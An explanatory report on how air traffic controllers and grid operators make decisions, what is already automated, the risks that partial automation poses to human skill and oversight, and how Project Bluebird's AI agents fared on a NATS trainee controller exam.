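# Why People Still Make the Decisions in Air Traffic and Power Grid Control Rooms, and How Far Automated Support Can Go

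## What controllers and grid operators do, and what is already automated

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them towards their destinations in good order. Transmission grid operation carries electricity over high-voltage lines from power plants to towns and factories without overloading the equipment on the way. People run both from control rooms that never close. An air traffic controller ("controller" in this report) gives pilots instructions they must follow. A grid operator ("operator") switches lines and other equipment remotely and tells power plants to change their output. The operator works for a grid company, the business responsible for the high-voltage network of a country or region.

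Computers in air traffic and power grid control rooms already collect measurements, predict what will happen next, sound warnings and in some cases act without human approval. But when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, or a power line is about to carry more than it should, a person usually works out what to do. Why do people still make these decisions, and how far can software go in proposing or making them before people lose the understanding they need to catch its errors and take over when it fails? Neither room is "fully human-operated" as a whole, although many single decisions in them can fairly be described that way, so it helps to follow one air traffic decision and one grid decision from start to finish.

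### A conflict between two aircraft

Decisions about a flight begin long before it departs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) divides them into strategic planning, years to months ahead; pre-tactical work, days to hours ahead; and tactical work, while the aircraft is in the air. The boundaries vary with the job. For supervisors organising the airspace on the day, *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) places pre-tactical decisions one to two hours ahead and tactical ones within minutes.

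At the strategic stage, planners try to match expected traffic to the number of controllers who will be on duty. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the main limit on capacity is how much traffic controllers can monitor on the day, so training and rostering staff is a large part of the planning.

Closer to the day, a supervisor decides how many sectors to open. A sector is a block of airspace that one controller or a small team handles. At the Swanwick centre of NATS, the company that controls en-route traffic over the United Kingdom, more than 350 controllers covered the upper airspace over England and Wales (NATS, 2015). At night, when few aircraft are flying, supervisors there combine sectors into very large blocks and need fewer staff. In the morning they split the blocks again, which reduces each controller's workload but requires more staff. Supervisors may also have to change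 the plan at short notice because the military claims part of the airspace or a controller falls ill during a shift.

Controllers deal with conflicts at the tactical stage. In this kind of airspace, two aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and a conflict is a predicted loss of that separation. Suppose one aircraft is climbing and its path will cross that of another already at its cruising level. At Swanwick, a set of tools called iFACTS predicts where both will be and marks the pair as a potential conflict. The controller then has to choose a response, such as stopping the climb 1,000 feet below the second aircraft, or turning the second aircraft to pass behind the first so that the first can keep climbing. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses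 both manoeuvres to illustrate what NATS teaches its trainees. Which manoeuvre is better depends on the rest of the traffic, how well each aircraft climbs and the height at which the controller has promised to hand each one to the next sector.

Before speaking to either pilot, the controller can try out a change of level, heading or speed in iFACTS and see the separation that would result (NATS, 2015). The controller then gives the instruction by radio and the pilot flies it. The software compares the flight with the recorded instruction and, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, warns the controller instantly if the aircraft departs from it.

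Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically at all times. Carvell and colleagues write that NATS also teaches trainees to leave the traffic in a state that will stay safe even if they give no further instructions. A controller who clears an aircraft to climb through another's level and plans to intervene later hasn't broken the separation rule, but has made safety depend on remembering to act and on a working radio.

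### A case of congestion on the grid

Grid operators follow a similar rule, which in their case is written into law. Electricity flows along all available paths at once, so when a line fails, its share of the power shifts to the other lines almost immediately, before operators can respond. Operators must therefore run the grid so that it can already withstand the next failure. This is called the N-1 rule, where N stands for all the elements in service and 1 for the one that fails. Under European Union rules for grid operation, the elements still working after a failure must be able to adapt to the new situation without exceeding their safety limits. The rule applies to a list of possible failures that each grid company draws up and simulates.

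Congestion therefore includes both a line that is already overloaded and a flow that would become too large if another line failed. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sorts these situations into states. In the normal state, flows and voltages are within limits and would stay within them after any listed failure, once the operator had used the available remedial actions. (A remedial action is any step that removes congestion.) In the alert state, flows and voltages are still within limits, but at least one listed failure would cause a violation that the available actions could not correct. In the emergency state, a limit has already been broken. The grid's present security therefore depends partly on having a workable plan for what to do next. Two grids with identical flows can be in different states if only one has a remedial action ready.

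In a typical hypothetical case, planning staff agree months ahead, at the strategic stage, to take a line out of service for repairs. The day before the work, at the pre-tactical stage, they simulate the grid using forecasts of demand, sunshine and wind and find that if a second line failed around noon, a third would be overloaded. They can postpone the repair, or prepare a remedial action and let the control room decide whether to use it. At eleven the next morning, the sun is stronger than forecast and analysis of the live grid shows the same overload risk, so the decision is now tactical.

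The regulation lists many actions the operator can take, including changes to transformer settings, new ways of connecting the lines that meet at a substation, and redispatch, which means paying some plants to produce less and others to produce more. As a last resort, the operator can cut off some consumers. The same rules require the grid company to prefer effective and economical actions, to weigh the risk that an action fails, and to act as close to real time as the urgency and the preparation time allow. If congestion is purely local and relieving it would cost money, the company may leave it alone. According to Mussi and colleagues, engineers rely heavily on experience to find a remedy. An engineer thinks of a possible one, tests it in a simulation, and tries another if the result is poor. If the problem affects a neighbouring grid or a power company, several people have to coordinate,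 and operating rules specify in advance who leads.

Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) write in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* that an action taken now changes which actions remain available later. A single simulation may not show this. Some equipment needs a pause before an operator can switch it again, and an arrangement that relieves one line at noon may overload another at three. The operator is therefore choosing a sequence of actions, but most control room software, according to these researchers, works on separate snapshots of the grid.

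### Four functions, and what software already does

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split such work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a single scale from manual to automatic cannot describe how automated the work is. For example, a smoke detector automates the first two functions and leaves the response to people, while a sprinkler automates all four.

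The grid has several automatic safeguards. The fastest are protection relays, which measure current and voltage at a line or transformer and open the circuit breakers when the readings indicate a fault, typically within a fraction of a second. Engineers set the thresholds in advance, and the relays act without human involvement. Lines that stay overloaded for too long may also be disconnected automatically, because a hot conductor expands and sags. This protects the line but shifts its flow onto other lines, which may make problems there worse.

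Frequency control is the second large area. European grids run at 50 cycles a second, and the frequency falls whenever consumers draw more power than plants supply. A figure from Agora Energiewende's *Types of balancing reserves in response to real-time imbalances* shows that some reserves contain the deviation within seconds, others restore the frequency over the following minutes, and slower ones replace them after about a quarter of an hour. Part of the restoration is automatic. A central program at the grid company sends new requests to power plants every 4 to 10 seconds, according to a study for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies.

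Software also picks which plants respond. ENTSO-E's *European balancing platforms frequently asked questions* explains that a shared platform called PICASSO selects the cheapest suitable offers across the participating countries every 4 seconds, and that suppliers must deliver in full within 5 minutes. A second platform, MARI, handles reserves that a person at the grid company decides to request. Software then selects the offers, and suppliers have 12.5 minutes to deliver. The word "manual" in this reserve's official name refers only to the person's decision to request the power.

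Other grid software analyzes the network but does not control it. State estimation combines many imperfect measurements with a model of the network and calculates the voltages and flows that fit them best. Contingency analysis starts from that estimate, simulates the loss of one listed element at a time, and calculates the effect on the rest of the network. European rules require grid companies to run it at least every 15 minutes. The rules also treat the loss of essential control room tools for more than 30 minutes as an emergency, even if every line is within its limits. Operators choose the remedial actions themselves, but they depend heavily on this software to know when one is needed.

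Air traffic software also does a lot of analysis. Flight data processing tracks where each aircraft is going and when it should reach each point on its route. The Mathematical Association's *National Air Traffic Services* describes part of the calculation used in Britain. The program extends an aircraft's present track in a straight line and checks whether that line passes within 10 nautical miles of the point the next stretch of route leads to. If so, it treats the flight as heading there, divides the remaining distance by the speed in that direction, *t* = *p*/*u*, and corrects the estimated times for all later points.

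Short-term conflict alert is the last ground-based warning. It projects the radar tracks forward to predict how close two aircraft will come. Suppose both fly straight at constant speed, and let **r** be the position of one relative to the other and **v** its relative velocity. They are closest at time *t* = −(**r**·**v**)/(**v**·**v**), when the distance between them is the length of **r** + *t***v**. If that distance is too small and the closest approach is soon enough, both aircraft flash on the controller's screen.

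Predicting conflicts further ahead needs a better model, since aircraft climb, turn and meet changing winds. iFACTS predicts aircraft paths 18 minutes ahead, using radar, weather data, a model of aircraft behaviour and the instructions the controller has entered. Controllers used to assess those paths themselves, according to Ingenia's *Creating Smarter Skies*, so the computer now does some of their mental work. Its predictions can still be wrong, and NATS has been working with European partners to make the potential conflicts shown on the screen more accurate.

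The table sets these systems beside the two decisions that have no comparable automation, the relief of congestion and the arrangement of sectors.

| System or task | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid** | | | | |
| Protection relays | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, by preset rule | Automatic |
| Automatic frequency control | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, including the choice of supplier | Automatic |
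| Manually requested reserves | Automatic | Software and operator | Operator requests an amount; software selects offers | Suppliers deliver on request |
| State estimation | Automatic | Automatic | None | None |
| Contingency analysis | Automatic | Automatic | None | None |
| Relief of congestion | Mostly automatic | Software finds the problem; operator tests remedies in simulation | Operator | Operator, by remote command or instruction to plants |
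| **Air traffic** | | | | |
| Flight data processing | Automatic | Automatic | None | None |
| Short-term conflict alert | Automatic | Automatic | None | None |
| Conflict prediction (iFACTS) | Automatic, plus controller's entries | Automatic; also tests the controller's ideas | Controller | Controller instructs; pilot flies |
| Splitting and merging sectors | Scattered over several systems | Mostly supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor and controllers |

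People do all the choosing in the air traffic rows, but not in the grid rows. The same grid control room handles both balancing and congestion, but the options are easier to compare for balancing. Frequency is one number for the whole interconnected grid, and more power from almost any plant will raise it. Offers on the balancing platforms are standard products with a price and a delivery time, so "best" has an agreed meaning. For congestion, the effect of a remedial action depends on exactly where it happens, and costs, future flexibility and the risk of a switching failure all count. This suggests that designers have automated choice where options were easy to compare or where a fault left no time for a person to act. The importance of the decision seems to have mattered less, since nobody proposes to operate relays by hand even though a wrongly set one can black out a region.

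### How far the decisions are unsupported

Carvell and colleagues make a claim that recurs in recent research: no system anywhere automates controllers' decision-making, and existing tools identify conflicts and predict paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take." This is true of the tools listed above. iFACTS comes closest to suggesting actions, since controllers can use it to check whether an idea will work, but they have to come up with the idea themselves.

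Still, the claim is broad for a remark in an introduction. Several of the paper's authors work at NATS and know British operations at first hand, but their study tests experimental software and does not survey control centres. Even in Britain, there is a borderline case. NATS reports that since March 2015, controllers at Heathrow have seen computer-generated markers on the final approach that show the minimum spacing behind each aircraft in a strong headwind. The markers give no instructions, but they set a target, so the controller largely has to decide how to reach it. Whether the claim holds worldwide depends on newer systems, such as SMART at the US Federal Aviation Administration and ARGOS, a European prototype that Carvell and colleagues call the closest anyone has come.

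Mussi and colleagues make two narrower claims, both consistent with the table. They say that supervisors alone decide when to split and merge sectors, using information scattered over different platforms, with no integrated system to help them. They also say that grid engineers have only limited access to decision support, meaning software that proposes or compares actions, and so explore remedies by hand. Even by their account, engineers have some decision support, and computers gather the information that supervisors use.

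These claims are based on expert testimony. The researchers described and analysed each kind of work in a workshop with people from two grid companies, RTE in France and TenneT in the Netherlands, and one air traffic organisation, NAV Portugal. The participants know their own control rooms well, but their accounts are weak evidence about supervisors in general, especially in air traffic control, where only one organisation took part.

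Agreement between these papers also adds less support than it seems to. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also write that grid engineers have limited access to automated decision support, but most of them co-wrote the Mussi paper too, and Viebahn and colleagues come largely from the same two grid companies. These groups are also developing software to fill the gap, which gives them a reason to stress it, though they may still be right. Leyli-abadi and colleagues do report one exception, GridOptions, which they call the first decision-support tool based on artificial intelligence to enter a grid control room. The "autopilot" at the Swiss grid company Swissgrid is another exception.

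Software now arguably gathers most of the information and does much of the analysis in both kinds of control room, and it chooses and acts by itself in grid protection and balancing. For conflicts, sectors and congestion, a person still works out what to do in most of the places researchers have described.

### The time available to decide

What people need in order to come up with an action depends a good deal on how much time they have. For the grid, Mussi and colleagues use a measure called the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. The measure works equally well for aircraft. The next two calculations are hypothetical examples with round numbers.

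Two aircraft are 60 nautical miles apart at the same height, flying straight at each other at 450 knots each. A knot is one nautical mile an hour, so they approach at 900 miles an hour, or 15 miles a minute. They have 55 miles to go before the distance between them drops to the 5-mile minimum:

(60 − 5) / 15 ≈ 3.7 minutes.

The two aircraft would meet only 20 seconds after breaching the minimum. If the radio exchange and the pilot's response take half a minute, and a climb of 1,000 feet takes another minute, the controller has to decide within about the first 2.2 of the 3.7 minutes. The controller is also looking after every other aircraft in the sector during that time.

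Looking further ahead helps, up to a point. Eighteen minutes before the breach, these two aircraft would be 275 nautical miles apart, quite possibly in different sectors and under different controllers. A prediction that far ahead is also more likely to be wrong, and a controller who acted on every one would turn many aircraft unnecessarily. Part of the skill is choosing a sensible moment to act between the first hint of a conflict and the last time to decide.

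For the grid, take an overload that a line can tolerate for 20 minutes. European rules allow such temporary overloads within set limits, provided that they do no physical damage. If the remedy, say a change in the output of a power plant, takes 12 minutes to work, then

20 − 12 = 8 minutes

remain in which to notice the problem, understand it, find a remedy and agree on it with anyone else concerned. Twelve minutes is a realistic order of magnitude: suppliers of manually requested reserves in Europe have 12.5. A switching action may work much faster and leave more time to think, if the operator can find one that solves the problem.

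Finding one is the hard part. Viebahn and colleagues studied a corner of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks will push large amounts of power through lines of modest capacity, and allowed changes at only seven substations. Reconfiguring one substation gives about 200 possible arrangements. With two there are about 15,000, and with three about 600,000. If each simulation takes one second, as the researchers assume, testing the 200 single changes takes a little over three minutes, well within the eight minutes. The 15,000 pairs would take more than four hours and the 600,000 triples about a week. Faster or parallel computers would shorten these times, but each further substation multiplies the work again.

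Removing all the overloads in the scenario took two or three changes. An operator who tested every single-substation option would therefore have used nearly half of the eight minutes without finding a full remedy. Operators in real control rooms instead test a handful of options, because they know from experience which substations affect which lines.

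## Why partial automation can weaken the person who must take over

Software that found remedies for congestion would save grid operators time but take away much of the practice they learn from. Bainbridge (1983) analyzed this problem for industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*, the paper that most later writing on the subject starts from.

### The ironies of automation

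A designer who regards people as slow and unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it can't handle a situation.

Taking over requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of watching, a former expert may handle the plant like a novice. Something has usually gone wrong when the operator has to take over, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than on an ordinary day.

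Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If software was installed to make decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

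Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the most spending on operator training. Bainbridge recommends that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainers have to teach general ways of solving problems.

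Controllers and grid operators do most of their work in their heads, so Bainbridge's points about knowledge matter more here than the loss of manual skill. People can invent a response to an unusual situation only if they know the system well, and they build that knowledge by using it and seeing what happens, not through classroom teaching alone. Bainbridge also considered software that only advises, the case closest to decision support. Someone who follows its advice reacts more slowly than someone who worked out the actions unaided, and gets no practice in thinking.

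### Lost skill, lost awareness and over-reliance

Suppose conflict-solving software has been in use for a year and proposes a climb that would take one aircraft into the path of another. A controller might approve it because a year of approving proposals has dulled the skill of judging them. A controller whose skill is intact might approve it after losing track of the other aircraft. A controller with both the skill and an up-to-date picture of the traffic might approve it because the software is nearly always right. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, draw the same distinction between lost skill, lost awareness and over-reliance. People who lose skill or awareness through automation are said to be "out of the loop".

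Skill fades slowly, and some kinds last longer than others. In the research that Gan and Gan review, airline pilots who rely on automation retain the ability to control the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is discouraging for control rooms, where the work is mostly mental. Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to stay active, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Newcomers may never acquire the skill at all. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who learn their work with AI agents.

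Operators can lose awareness of the situation within a single shift. They rely on remembering the results of earlier predictions and decisions, such as which problems they have dealt with and which they have put off. According to Bainbridge, operators of manually run plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to build up this picture. In the two earlier examples, the controller had about two minutes to decide and the operator had eight. With so little time, even a skilled person who had only been supervising would have to act on very little information.

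Operators can rely too much on automation even when their skill and awareness are intact. Gan and Gan cite research in which people missed problems that an imperfect aid failed to flag and followed its wrong advice. Experts made the same errors, and neither training nor instructions prevented them. Manual practice therefore helps with lost skill but little else. Designers hope that explanations will improve awareness and reduce over-reliance, but experiments are needed to test this.

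### When advice makes results worse

A small calculation shows how good the checking has to be. All the numbers in it are invented. A controller working alone chooses a wrong action in 0.1% of cases, or 100 times in 100,000. The software is wrong in 0.5%, or 500 times. The controller now adopts the software's advice unless something looks wrong, and misses 30% of its errors:

0.5% × 0.30 = 0.15%.

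So 150 wrong decisions get through. That is 50% more than without the software, even though the controller has caught 350 errors, which may feel like a good record.

Write *h* for the error rate of the person alone, *s* for that of the software and *c* for the share of the software's errors that the person catches. The aided error rate is *s*(1 − *c*). It is no higher than *h* as long as

*c* ≥ 1 − *h*/*s* = 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

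The person must therefore catch 80% of the software's errors to break even. Better software lowers this threshold. With an error rate of 0.2%, the person has to catch only half the errors, and with 0.1%, they don't have to catch any. But people may well check a tool less carefully once it rarely fails. If they missed 60% of the errors at the 0.2% rate, 0.12% of decisions would be wrong, compared with 0.1% without the software.

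Two checks are therefore not always better than one. If the controller solved every case before looking at the advice, and the controller and software made errors independently, both would be wrong in only 0.1% × 0.5% = 0.0005% of cases. The 0.15% figure is 300 times higher because looking over a proposal for faults is a much weaker check than solving the problem. But solving every case first would save no work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Their errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since traffic that is hard for the software may be hard for the controller too.

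The calculation leaves out the harm people do by rejecting good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) has a formula that includes it, for people who form their own answer first. Rearranged to give the error rate, it is

*hs* + (1 − *h*)*sa* + *h*(1 − *s*)(1 − *b*),

where *a* is how often a person who was right gives in to wrong advice, and *b* how often a person who was wrong accepts right advice. With *a* at 30% and *b* at 90%, the total is about 0.16%. Stubbornness adds only 0.01 percentage points here, because this controller is seldom wrong to begin with. Where the software is the more accurate of the two, rejecting its advice costs more, and people generally do better by accepting it more readily.

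Errors also differ in severity. The software would be worth having if its 150 errors only sent aircraft on longer routes, while the controller's 100 included two aircraft passing too close. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. It requires both sides' error rates, the probability of a failure, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. The comparison also leaves out workload. It uses a fixed error rate of 0.1%, although a controller with twice as many aircraft to look after will probably make more mistakes.

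### Why intermediate automation is the difficult case

Norman (1990) argues in *Problem of Automation* that the trouble comes from automation with an intermediate level of intelligence, which can take over ordinary work from people but cannot handle every abnormal situation. Norman advises making it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

Partial automation can lead to more failures than either no automation or nearly complete automation. In another invented example, a controller working without software gets 10 of 10,000 conflicts wrong, or 0.1%. Software then takes over 9,900 and hands back the hardest 100. The controller, now out of practice, fails in 20 of those, compared with at most 10 of the same 100 before. If the software could handle all but one of the 10,000, there would be at most one failure, however unprepared the controller was. The danger depends on how often someone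 has to take over, multiplied by how badly the takeover goes. Takeovers don't arise without automation, which also keeps the controller in practice, and they are rare when automation is nearly complete.

That is why protection relays are a poor argument for automating half of a controller's job. A relay has a narrow task, and nobody is expected to step in while it opens a circuit breaker. Bainbridge likewise argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the automation can also shut the process down to give people time to think, but nobody can stop an aircraft in the air while a controller catches up.

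*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a related mathematical result. If people and software draw on much the same information, and people treat the software's advice as fresh evidence, sufficiently accurate software does better alone than with a person correcting it. A person who weighed the advice perfectly would always improve on the software alone. The result covers only accuracy while the software is working, so it gives no reason to remove the person who takes over when the software stops.

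Organisations may also drift into the middle for sensible reasons. Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much human checking skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. With the best checker, 99.3% of errors are detected while it works, against 86.8% with the weakest. But the organisation with the best checker stops paying for routine practice, because a good checker makes human skill less valuable on ordinary days. Its average costs fall, but when the checker first fails, its staff detect only 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% in the organisation with the weakest checker. Retraining after the failure comes too late for the first decisions. These figures too are illustrative.

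Norman disputes part of the diagnosis. He blames the equipment's design, which gives people too little feedback while it works, so they are surprised when it reaches its limits. If he is right, better displays would remove much of the danger without less automation. They would help most with lost awareness, but it is harder to see how a display could replace years of practice in choosing actions.

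### How well the theory holds up

Much of the direct evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only two three-month periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

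A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of an AI aid. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate decline, and it did not count smaller growths. Together, the two studies do not settle whether the effect exists for this task or how large it is. The aids in both studies only pointed out suspicious spots, so they took over less of the thinking than software that proposes what to do.

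The broader trade-off is still disputed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their earlier analysis of 18 experiments. In that analysis, more automation generally improved results while it worked and worsened them when it failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, which is also the step from conflict prediction or contingency analysis to decision support. However, most participants were students.

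Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with professional nuclear operators in a full simulator and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues reply that the fault in the experiment was a valve that failed to close, while the support software kept working. They are defending their own theory, but their objection is strong, because the theory concerns what happens when the aid itself fails, and an aid that keeps working during an emergency should help. They also point out that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. But they concede that the evidence from complex, realistic work "remains ambiguous".

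### The risk of leaving the work to people

The comparison so far has been with a person who makes few mistakes when working alone, which favours manual work. Mussi and colleagues report that operators in both fields already carry a heavy mental load, and they have more actions to choose from as traffic and grids grow. Bainbridge found that people are impressive problem solvers without time pressure but less effective under it. In two results from Bainbridge's paper, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but performance in a busy cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot.

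Suppose that heavy traffic raises the unaided error rate in the break-even calculation from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the controller still misses 30% of the software's errors, the same software now halves the number of wrong decisions, and the controller has to catch only 40% of its errors to break even. The benefit shrinks if a busy controller checks less carefully. People may also reject the help. Bainbridge quotes an older study in which they overrode the computer much more often when the load was heavy.

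Control rooms usually avoid such overload in other ways. Supervisors split sectors or hold back traffic, and grid companies keep larger margins or pay plants to change their output. The limits of manual work therefore probably cause delay and expense more often than accidents. Delay and expense will grow as traffic and solar power increase, and so will the pressure to use software to raise those limits.

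Raising the number of aircraft each controller handles makes a takeover harder. If software allowed a controller to handle 20 aircraft instead of 12 (invented figures again) and then stopped, the controller would have to manage all 20 alone, more than even a fully practised person could have handled before. Besides regular practice, the centre would need a way to reduce the traffic before the controller ran out of time.

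## Tests of whether software can make the decisions

The simplest reason to leave these decisions to people would be that software makes them badly. Researchers in both fields have tested this by giving the decisions to agents, programs that choose actions by themselves. In the published air traffic tests, no agent has passed the first exam that human trainees take. On the grid, software can now plan a day's switching in minutes, at least in theory.

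### An exam for air traffic agents

The most realistic air traffic test comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The partners built a digital twin of British airspace, a simulation that draws on recorded traffic and weather, and developed agents to control the aircraft in it. Carvell and colleagues tested the agents with the exam used at NATS's training college. New trainees at the college take a five-month Basic course that follows the UK regulator's requirements. They practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway and are then examined on exercises they have not seen before. The agents' developers could run the practice exercises as often as they liked but had no access to the exam exercises.

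The exam consists of three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches each one, grades every competency on a four-point scale and writes a report to justify the grades. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate needs a satisfactory rating in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and one small slip rarely affects the result, but a repeated flaw in technique does.

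Trainees are responsible for six competencies, and the agents are responsible for four of these: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. Coordination means delivering each aircraft to the next sector as agreed. The researchers left out communication because the agents send instructions as data. They also left out human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

To test whether instructors grade consistently, the researchers replayed 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors score each one independently. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Randomly shuffling the scores produced a far lower correlation, so the agreement was not luck. Instructors agreed about agents as much as they did about trainees. But 0.59 is only moderate agreement, and a borderline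 result could depend on which instructor was watching. The written reports and the separate assessor reduce that risk.

### Why Hawk and Falcon failed

The first two candidates, in January 2025, worked in very different ways. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers and instructors. The rules form a decision tree, a series of questions about the traffic that ends in an instruction. One set keeps aircraft apart, and another tries to shorten their routes and get them to their cruising level sooner.

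Falcon instead searches for a plan whose paths are safe and efficient and end at the agreed exit. It describes each aircraft's path as a series of points with a height at each. Its search method, an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, generates a batch of varied plans, picks out the best and generates the next batch around them.

Both failed, with the assessor rating Hawk unsatisfactory in all four competencies and Falcon in all but coordination. Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit a fixed requirement of every plan. Hawk missed the exit level with three aircraft, and its short-term plans didn't always account for the overall situation. Falcon tended to use highly optimised paths rather than the orderly, repeatable technique that instructors teach.

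The safety ratings are the most revealing. In their comments, the assessors reported no loss of separation by either agent, but both agents fell short of NATS's stricter standard, that the traffic must stay safe without further instructions. Hawk's assessor counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction. For example, an agent may correctly predict that two aircraft will pass 6 miles apart and leave them alone. The aircraft may still pass only 4 miles apart if the wind changes or a pilot reacts late, because nothing in the plan prevents it.

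In *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by the air traffic trade association CANSO, Richard Cannon, a principal researcher at NATS, attributes part of the failure to limited processing power. He says the team had to restrict how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and the agent then struggled with long-term planning. He considers its design solid. Limited processing power may well explain that agent's weak planning, but it is a poor explanation for the performance of Hawk, which improved because its developers changed its rules.

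They revised Hawk to spot conflicts sooner, move aircraft into position early and give priority to exit levels. Hawk took the exam again in August 2025 and got satisfactory ratings in controlling, planning and coordination, but it failed because its safety rating was still unsatisfactory. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes this result as close to a passing grade. That is true of the number of competencies passed, but safety is the core of the job. Carvell and colleagues also refer to a single set of three exam exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same ones again after its developers had read detailed reports on its first attempt.

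The project has five mature agents, some of which use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The two exam rounds covered only Hawk and Falcon, and the second was more than a year ago, so the results give little indication of what the best current software could do.

Passing would not have shown that either agent could do a controller's job. The Basic course is an early stage of training, and the agents were tested on a reduced version of its exam. They didn't have to negotiate with neighbouring sectors, keep the flight records up to date or handle aircraft whose transponders had failed. Developers could switch off the wind if their agent couldn't cope with it. The exercises were also designed to make every agreed exit level achievable.

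### Mallard and the planned live trial

Mallard, a newer Bluebird agent, addresses the safety problem. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that rule-based agents generally treat a standard manoeuvre as safe, although solving one conflict can create a worse one further along. Mallard also uses rules, but it simulates every plan before acting on it.

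It first gives each aircraft its most efficient route and simulates up to an hour of traffic. It then repeats the simulation with different winds, pilots who respond slowly, and a 15-minute radio failure during which every aircraft keeps following its last instruction. The radio failure is almost a literal test of the standard that Hawk and Falcon failed.

If two aircraft come too close in any of these simulations, Mallard picks a remedy from a ranked list of controllers' techniques, such as sending one aircraft up and the other down, and simulates the whole sector again. If the remedy creates a conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard tries to solve that too, and if it can't, it goes back and tries a different first remedy. It issues instructions only once it has a plan that is safe for every aircraft, and it repeats the cycle every few seconds.

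So much simulation would take too long if aircraft could go anywhere. With headings in steps of 5 degrees and about 20 flight levels, one aircraft has 72 × 20 = 1,440 options and a pair has about two million. Mallard reduces the number of options by working only in airspace where fixed GPS-guided routes have a parallel lane on each side. Three lanes and 20 levels give 60 options for one aircraft and 3,600 for a pair. The two outer lanes are 7 nautical miles apart, more than the 5-mile minimum, so aircraft in them stay separated as long as they keep to their lanes.

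Evidence for Mallard is still limited. Its developers have walked controllers through its behaviour, and it has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, but Kent and colleagues report no exam result.

The project's biggest planned test was a live shadow trial, in which agents would receive real traffic data and make decisions that nobody would carry out. Cannon told IBTimes UK that the team aimed to run such trials by the end of the project in 2026, and Aerospace America also reported plans for a 2026 experiment with real-time data. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) still described the trial as an aim, and the team was still developing the link to live data. In March 2026, NATS's *Project Bluebird* page did not mention that a trial had taken place. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of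 a trial or its results.

NATS (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 a platform based on the digital twin helped assess human applicants for controller training.

Even a successful shadow trial would test only how an agent begins to solve a problem, not how its solution would have turned out. The real aircraft follow the human controller's instructions, so once the agent would turn an aircraft that the controller leaves alone, the traffic no longer matches the agent's plan.

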